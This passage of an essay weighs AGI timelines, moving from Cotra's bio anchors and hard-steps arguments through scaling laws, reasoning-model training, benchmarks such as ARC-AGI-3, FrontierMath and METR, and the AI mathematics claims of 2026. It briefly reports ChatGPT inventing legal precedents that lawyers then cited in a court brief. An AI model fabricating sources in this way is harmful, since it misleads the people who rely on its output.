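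Her serious mistake was about better methods, which let developers get the same result from less computation. She expected additional computation and better methods together to be worth 3.6 times as much computation each year. Alexander cites later data that put the figure at 10.7, with a factor of 3.6 from additional computation and 3.0 from better methods. Over five years, the total would grow about 600-fold at her rate and about 140,000-fold at the later one.

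Cotra had relied on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, and said she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of her model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

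This is a good but partial result for the method, because the corrected model still takes Cotra's biological estimates for granted, and nobody will know whether they were any good until someone builds an AGI. *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports a criticism of these estimates by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra judged that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, mostly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that she would have got nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, because hardly any of these comparisons involve the state of AI.

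*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) goes further and rejects the whole method. Multiplying rough guesses works well if each is off by only about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel, and five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of five. The method fails if one of the quantities is irrelevant to the question, and in the evolution anchor over 90 per cent of the computation happens in nematodes.

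Alexander argued that this does little harm, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave a sensible estimate in the middle. His critic imagines an economist whose growth forecast allows for the return of Christ at one end and generous aliens at the other. The two possibilities might cancel out too, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

Alexander and his critic also disagree about whether AI has changed in a way that Cotra's model couldn't represent. Since 2024, developers have improved AI systems a lot by letting them compute for longer before they answer. Cotra's model of training compute leaves this out. Alexander thinks the gain is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, while his critic thinks it explains much of the recent progress.

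The objection about worms is fair if we treat 10⁴¹ as a prediction, but weaker if we treat it as a loose upper limit, as many of the people who use the figure do. If that much trial and error was enough to produce human intelligence once, it doesn't matter whether the worms were relevant, because leaving them out could only shorten the search. However, an upper limit based on a single success is reliable only if that success was not a fluke.

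### Would we notice if evolution had been lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) why we can't assume that human intelligence was likely to evolve. Only intelligent beings can ask how their intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, however rarely this happens elsewhere.

Suppose there are a trillion planets like the early Earth. Intelligence appears on one in ten of them if it is easy to evolve, and on one in a billion if it is hard, and we start out thinking the two cases equally likely. There would be 100 billion planets with intelligent observers in the easy case and 1,000 in the hard case, but in both cases every observer would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. We would therefore expect to find the same thing on Earth either way, so the odds stay at fifty-fifty. If we instead picked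 one of the trillion planets at random and found intelligent life there, we should become almost certain that intelligence is easy to evolve, because that discovery is 100 million times more likely in the easy case.

If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a billion, one success takes a billion planets' worth of computation on average, which would be 10⁵⁰ FLOP by Cotra's figures.

Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Some think our existence is evidence for whichever possibility contains more observers. The easy case has 100 million times as many, so on this view we should be almost certain of it.

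Other animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on settling this. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably something like a flatworm. Our last common ancestor with crows lived over 300 million years ago. Yet octopuses solve puzzles and crows make tools, with brains built quite differently from ours. We would be here even if octopuses and crows were stupid, so we weren't bound to find them intelligent. Their intelligence suggests that fairly clever animals can evolve from ones with simple nervous systems without extraordinary luck.

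Neither octopuses nor crows do science, so the step from their abilities to ours could still be extremely unlikely. Their flatworm-like ancestor may also have had an unusually promising kind of nervous system, in which case all its clever descendants owe their intelligence to the same piece of luck.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model of such luck, in which evolution had to pass through several "hard steps" before producing observers. Each step would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Candidates include the origin of life and the first complex cells. If there are n of these steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is roughly proportional to Tⁿ.

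With six steps, doubling the time makes success 2⁶, or 64, times as likely, whereas doubling the number of planets only doubles the chance. Suppose the six steps are so hard that only one planet in 10²⁰ completes them. A single planet that stayed habitable a few thousand times as long would probably complete them. A computer simulation could also keep running, so allowing for luck adds much less computation than simulating all the failed planets would. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate of this kind by the forecaster Ege Erdil, in which selection effects raise the computation required by at most six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

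Erdil also gives a reason why the adjustment might be zero. On planets where evolution succeeds, hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the available time, which on Earth would put them hundreds of millions of years apart. He thinks the abilities that matter for general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, which is too quick for a typical hard step. But if we count from the first animals with well-developed nervous systems, human-level intelligence took about 500 million years to evolve, which is about as long as a hard step should take.

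There may have been no hard steps at all, as Daniel Mills and three colleagues argued in a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The usual evidence for a hard step is that something evolved only once. Mills and colleagues answer that it may have evolved several times in lineages that later died out, or that the first lineage to evolve it may have kept others from doing so. They also think humans appeared late largely because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. For most of its history, for example, the air contained too little oxygen for large, active animals.

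Mills and colleagues offer this as an alternative rather than a proof, and it is hard to test because lost lineages may leave no trace. If they are right, the Earth's history needed no great luck, and it is more reasonable to use its computation as an upper limit. But even if there were hard steps, many wouldn't matter for AI. Developers start with computers and electricity, so they needn't repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. Only an unlikely step in the development of intelligence itself would be a reason to expect AI to be harder to build.

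### Birds, brains and aeroplanes

Many sceptics argue that AGI is hard to build because the brain is extremely complicated, it learns from far less data than our machines need, and nobody understands how it works. According to a 2021 argument, these facts are almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would be good enough for an engineer. Our brains would look exactly as they do now even if a simple network ten times their size were enough for AGI.

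Birds are the main example. Aeroplanes didn't need many of the features of birds that engineers in 1900 couldn't reproduce, such as feathers that grow back and the ability to soar for hours without flapping. They did need an engine that was powerful enough for its weight. Historical data on engines show that the first aeroplanes flew at about the time when engines caught up with bird muscle in power for their weight. The Wrights' experiments helped them to fly first, but on this view the decade of the first flight depended on engines. The corresponding benchmark for AI would be the computation a human brain does in one lifetime.

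A sceptic can strengthen the objection by naming something the brain does and arguing both that AGI needs it and that researchers won't find a way to do it soon. The obvious candidate is learning from little data, but a commenter pointed out that EfficientZero, a game-playing program from 2021, had already made surprisingly fast progress on this with fairly simple changes.

Other comments point out weaknesses in the analogy. Nuclear fusion supports the opposite conclusion, since an optimist could have named the required temperature and density decades ago and assumed that only details remained. Flight may also be an easier problem than human-level intelligence, since it evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once.

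The original argument's author tried to show that enough power makes clever design unnecessary by describing a crude flying machine that would supposedly stay upright because its weight hung below its rotors. A commenter explained that hanging the weight low doesn't stabilise such a craft, and the author conceded the error but kept the conclusion. More power does make it easier to find a design that works, but somebody still has to work out how to control the machine.

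The author called the case of flight only weak evidence about AI, which seems right. It does suggest a rough prediction that AGI should arrive within a few years of the first training runs to use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. Cotra estimates this at 10²⁴ FLOP, which Google's PaLM passed in 2022. The cruder estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain gives 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest runs passed only around 2025.

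## What has scaling achieved without a theory?

The developers who paid for the largest training runs had no theory of intelligence. They relied on what had worked before in AI research and on formulas fitted to their own experiments.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, wrote the best-known summary of that record, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argues that over 70 years of research, general methods that use more computation have done far better than methods that build in human knowledge.

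Chess is his clearest example. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through about 200 million positions a second. The disappointed researchers objected that people don't play chess by brute force. About twenty years later the same thing happened in Go, where the winning programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, researchers who programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to others who used statistics and far more computation.

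Sutton's explanation is that available computation hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and the added knowledge then gets in the way because it makes the program more complicated and harder to scale up.

Sutton chose his examples with hindsight, and all of them have an obvious measure of success, such as winning a game or recognising a word. The successful systems also contained some human knowledge. Deep Blue's makers wrote its rules for judging positions with help from a grandmaster, and the networks that came to dominate image recognition have a built-in assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. So the history supports building in less human knowledge, but not leaving it out entirely. It also gives no way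 to work out how much computation a particular ability will need.

Sutton ends the essay by calling for machines that can make discoveries as people do, rather than machines that contain what people have already discovered. LLMs don't fit this goal well, because they learn from trillions of words of what people have already discovered. In a 2025 podcast interview, he argued that LLMs are not the way to real intelligence because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

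### Formulas for a model's error

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the error per token, L, fell very regularly as the computation, C, increased:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

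Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger networks and only a little on more text. This was a mistake. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the two effects:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
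- 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next.

DeepMind then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. It took nearly as much computation to train, and its predicted error is higher, at 1.993. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests.

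Hoffmann and colleagues recommended dividing extra computation equally between parameters and text. With ten times Chinchilla's computation, both would grow by a factor of √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.0565 + 0.1182 = 1.865

The error is the negative logarithm of the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token. That probability rises from e^(−1.937), or 14.4 per cent, to 15.5 per cent. Unlimited scaling would raise it only to 18.5 per cent.

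These numbers need a correction. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered much of the original data from a graph and found that the formula fitted it badly. The program that did the fitting had stopped too early. Their version is:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The corrected formula predicts an error of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 with ten times the computation. It still supports the advice to divide computation about equally between model size and training data. The two versions nearly agree for models like those DeepMind had trained, but the correction raises the lowest possible error from 1.69 to 1.82, a large difference for anyone extrapolating to much bigger models.

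Neither version of the formula has a term for arithmetic, translation or planning, so nobody could have used the curve for text prediction to foresee how GPT-3's arithmetic would improve with size. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, a model with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the full model, with 175 billion, always got them right. The smaller model got under 10 per cent of three-digit additions right, and the full model got about 80 per cent.

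Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that jumps like this come partly from the scoring. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a whole three-digit answer right only 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, of the time. If it gradually improves to 90 per cent per digit, its score jumps to 73 per cent. Some abilities are therefore more predictable for someone who knows what to measure. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But on a test of judging decisions without hindsight, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

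### Training on answers that a program can check

Larger models did not improve on everything. On ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzle test, the best score from a plain language model rose only from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with far more computation per puzzle. It had been trained partly on the public puzzles, but the main change was that developers had begun to use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and to let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

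The training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. It receives a problem x, such as a mathematics question with a known answer, and writes several attempts, y₁, y₂ and so on. A program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The parameters θ then move in this direction:

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

Here r̄ is the average reward, and p(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gives its own attempt. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt has a weight of +0.75, so every step in it becomes more likely, and each wrong one has a weight of −0.25. The program doesn't have to identify the good steps, because over many problems they appear more often in right attempts.

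If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, and training on human text provides those first successes. This is one reason reinforcement learning became much more useful after language models grew large.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying this kind of training directly to a language model, without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a competition for strong American high school students rose from 16 to 71 per cent. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its own work, although nobody had programmed it to.

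OpenAI's developers also found, by trying it, that longer reasoning brought gains they had not expected. In a Scientific American interview about the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu said the team had extended the model's thinking time from minutes to hours and got "surprising gains." Her colleague Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, said the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. The interview also includes a warning that the tasks that matter for AGI will be harder to mark as right or wrong.

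Some of the new methods needed little computation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the "refinement loop" the defining theme of the 2025 competition. In this loop, a program proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback on how well it works, and revises it repeatedly. Some entrants did this with networks of only 7 million parameters, which had no training on general text, and reached competitive scores.

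So the recent progress is better evidence for trial and measurement than for scaling alone. Sceptics who said that making text predictors larger would stop being enough were largely right, but researchers found what to add within a few years, without a theory of intelligence.

### Tests that are hard to memorise

Since LLMs train on much of the internet, a good score on a test may only show that the answers were in the training data. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, therefore keeps many of its puzzles private. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts. Leading AI systems at first scored below 10 per cent, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85 per cent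 in February 2026.

In ARC-AGI-3, the version with unfamiliar games, a player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got very different scores with the two harnesses ARC Prize used to test it.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness (per cent) | Provider Adapter harness (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
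| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in what they preserve between requests. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses long histories so that they fit. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also ran about 3.7 times faster on the games it solved both ways.

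OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

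Which score to use depends on the purpose. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol was using the standard harness, and Astra's score with that harness was 62.7, which is still a huge improvement. For judging whether machines can learn unfamiliar games at all, the 99.9 seems reasonable, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too.

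Astra's notes suggest that it was doing more than trying moves at random. It invented a shorthand for where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should come next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is good evidence that it can learn new rules, but weaker evidence about how it would handle messier problems, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

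FrontierMath, by contrast, tests mathematics that requires extensive prior knowledge. Epoch AI commissioned the problems from professional mathematicians. The hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. OpenAI claims a score of 98 per cent in *GPT-6 Astra*, and in September 2026 Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models.

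There are reasons to be cautious about FrontierMath results. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42 per cent of all its problems. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. A model can also sometimes find a correct answer without being able to prove it. Unsolved problems are a better test in these respects, because they have no known answers that could leak.

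METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asks how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to an AI system's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

- t is the time that a skilled person needs.
- h is the system's time horizon.
- β describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

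The system succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon (t = h). If β is 1, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

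From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about every four and a half months. The figures for GPT-5 and earlier come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, and a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. If a system can do nearly all of them, the test can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. METR's trend is therefore strong evidence of progress up to early 2026, but it doesn't show whether progress continued at the same rate after that. The tasks also have clear instructions and reliable scoring, which many jobs lack.

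### New mathematics

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website listed the problems as open, used the word to mean that he didn't know of a solution.

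Within months, models began to produce proofs themselves. In February 2026 mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten problems from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that each problem needed a complete argument that only specialists could easily judge. An internal OpenAI model attempted all ten with limited human supervision. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts thought at least five attempts were probably right, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

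The clearest success came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had proposed in 1946 that even in the best arrangement, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, as it does in a suitably chosen square grid. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* describes how the model found a better arrangement, in which the number of pairs per point grows by roughly 1 per cent each time the number of points doubles. The conjecture ruled out any such steady gain, which amounts to a factor of 2.7 after 100 doublings.

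The model used algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had considered far-fetched for this problem. It kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems. The obvious approach, building ever larger patterns from one number system, leads back to Erdős's limit. Nine outside mathematicians checked and shortened the proof. Bloom, one of them, explained that to find it, a person would have needed to expect Erdős to be wrong, spend a long time on the problem and know a specialised part of number theory. The model used old tools in a new way that people could understand.

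In September OpenAI announced a much more famous result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a smooth flow obeying these equations can break down. OpenAI's system concluded that it can, with a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 copies of the model worked together for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens, or about a hundred books' worth of text per copy.

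Another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have struggled to learn anything from its 166 pages. They had also expected this to be the next Millennium Problem solved. Two researchers working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. So the result is a less convincing example of independent discovery than the work on Erdős's problem.

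On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so most attempts produced nothing it thought worth publishing. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a proof in Lean.

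More claims followed in October and November, and Anthropic released proofs of its own.

| Claim | Date in 2026 | Computer check in Lean | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes flow can break down | 8 September | Yes | Mathematicians believe the result |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October | About 42 per cent of main results by late November | Some errors found, most work unreviewed |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Yes | No verdict by 7 November |
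| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | No public proof | A committee of five physicists has the proof |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | Yes | No complete expert review made public |
| Exact exponent for matrix multiplication | 24 November | A narrower version | None announced |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Computer scientists had generally assumed this was true, and hundreds of papers relied on it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports OpenAI's claim that its model found a faster method. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis agreed to examine the claim, but said nobody should take their involvement as certification. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported in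 early November that Anthropic also had a proof against the hypothesis.

The conjecture VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart to the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of it on the same day. Three independently written checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

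A Lean check is very strong evidence that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but it doesn't show that the code expresses the claim in the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes differs from the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem.

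The matrix result has a similar gap. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and by 2024 mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI claims that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, although many had hoped it would be close to 2. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the lower limit in OpenAI's paper covers methods that use division, but the Lean proof doesn't cover them.

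Most of the October manuscripts lack even this protection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be right or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without those, it is hard to tell how reliable the system is or what kinds of problem it cannot solve.

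Even if many of the claims fail, enough have survived to show that a machine can produce original mathematics even if its makers have no theory of how mathematicians think. Deutsch could reply that a proof nobody understands is not yet an explanation. That objection applies to the Navier–Stokes paper so far, but not to the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

### What sceptics predicted

An online post from October 2025 put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well below 0.1 per cent. Its author argued that LLMs mostly memorise, that benchmarks overstate their abilities, and that there is too little data to train them quickly on tasks with many steps. A commenter predicted that within two years LLMs would work through the mathematical literature and combine earlier results to solve open problems. The author replied that mathematicians were using existing LLMs only as search tools. That was a good description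 of GPT-5's supposed Erdős solutions that month. But the author said that if an LLM, when asked, read the literature and came up with new proofs, that would count as a novel idea.

The models met the author's standard, in substance, in less than a year, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture probably met it in May. However, OpenAI has not published the prompts behind the October manuscripts, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the model received. People also posed most of the problems, as far as anyone knows.

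The same post suggested other tests that LLMs would fail, such as playing a video game too new to appear in their training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. The post also noted that people could solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 while the best AI systems scored under 30 per cent. Four months later, Gemini scored 85 per cent. These results don't refute the forecast, which remains open until 2032. But LLMs' failures on such tests were among the main reasons for giving AGI less than one chance in a thousand, and that confidence is hard to defend without them.

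In April 2023, Sarah Constantin argued that machine learning was not on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. About a year later, in *Rethinking AI*, she withdrew this claim and said the industry would probably create fully intelligent minds sooner or later. She had assumed that nobody would pay for expensive, unfashionable research, and she changed her mind partly because investors put $675 million into the robot maker Figure AI and researchers with unusual ideas about AGI managed to raise money. She now expects that even if LLMs are missing something, somebody will get an adequate chance to look for it.

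One prediction she kept has held up so far. She bet that no drug would enter clinical trials without laboratory tests on cells or molecules before the animal tests, reasoning that too little of what matters about the physical world is written down. AI systems now help design drugs, but developers still test those drugs in the laboratory.

Steven Pinker made a related point in June 2022, in a debate published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He argued that scientists who thought a thousand times faster would not advance science a thousand times faster, because experiments take time. The successes of 2026 do little to test his claim, because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. Pinker also observed that GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of text, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child talks well after three years. That gap has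 not closed, since later models have trained on trillions of words.

Pinker was less accurate about what the models would be useful for. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. Within a year people were using its successors for both, and a New York court fined two lawyers over a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. Aaronson had replied that we would know much more by the end of the decade, including whether these models could produce original mathematical proofs. By November 2026, according to Root.cz, he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in his field, might not be far off.

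ARC Prize, which designed the ARC-AGI-3 test, underestimated AI models. Before the launch, it expected them to keep needing many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. The model Astra used about half as many actions as the typical human player.

Sceptics have done better against optimists who named a date. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Demand for radiologists has since grown. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He later said that this had come true at Anthropic and some companies it works with, but it had not across programming as a whole. Both predictions misjudged how soon AI would change a whole profession, which depends on reliability,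 regulation and habit as well as on how well a model does in tests.

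## What do the systems still fail at, and is a missing theory the reason?

A sceptic can accept that AI systems have improved enormously and still deny that they are getting closer to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, adapting a phrase from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that a continuous path leads from the earliest programs to human-level AI, so that every improvement counts as progress along it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

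A monkey that climbs a 30-metre tree does get closer to the moon, by about one part in 13 million of the distance. But it cannot climb higher than the tree, and if it tracked only how fast it was climbing, it would not notice this limit until it was near the top.

Mitchell lists three systems that people hailed as first steps towards general intelligence: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. She was right about the first two, since neither led to a more general system, but GPT-3 is a harder case. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a forum post from 2021, agrees that the fallacy is real, because researchers often tune a method to one task and overestimate how well it will work on others. But the reviewer thought GPT-3 was already somewhat general, and guessed that it had 1 per cent of general intelligence, against 0.001 per cent for a chess program. Those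 figures put GPT-3 closer to general intelligence, a factor of 100 away, than to the chess program, a factor of 1,000 away. The numbers are invented, but the reviewer was right that generality comes in degrees.

Several kinds of evidence could help show whether current methods can lead to human-level intelligence or will stop short of it. Two are whether systems improve at whole jobs that people want done, as well as at tests that stand in for those jobs, and whether they improve at tasks their developers didn't train them for. A third is persistent failure. If one ability stayed near zero through several generations of models while everything else improved, it would be a good candidate for something the methods can't produce. None of this evidence could prove that the methods won't reach a limit later.

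Developers might overcome a weakness by scaling up what they already do or by finding a new method through trial and measurement, or they might need a theory of intelligence first. Critics of present AI often don't distinguish between these possibilities, but only the need for a theory would support the comparison with spaceflight.

### Open-ended research

The mathematical results of 2026 answered definite problems, and other people or programs could check them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at research without such a check. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. They gave an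 AI agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, the central question of each paper but not the findings.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for experiments, and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They gave it 2 out of 6 on one question and 1 out of 6 on the other, both clear rejections.

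The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and surveyed the literature. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents went wrong after that. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other project, the agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no approach of this kind would work, which the reviewer called a huge leap.

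Both agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and never started over, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software to check whether their setup had caused the failures. This agent found better data and spent its whole budget in just over two days, but otherwise it failed in much the same ways.

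Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already chosen a different way to answer the question. Some of the study's leading authors also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. These are reasons to want more such studies, though neither decision seems to have been close.

Without earlier scores on these questions, no trend can be measured. Trial runs without extended reasoning produced worse papers, so longer reasoning helped somewhat. The models are also no longer the newest. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and that, by OpenAI's own measurements, it scores higher than its predecessor on professional work.

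### Office work on a computer

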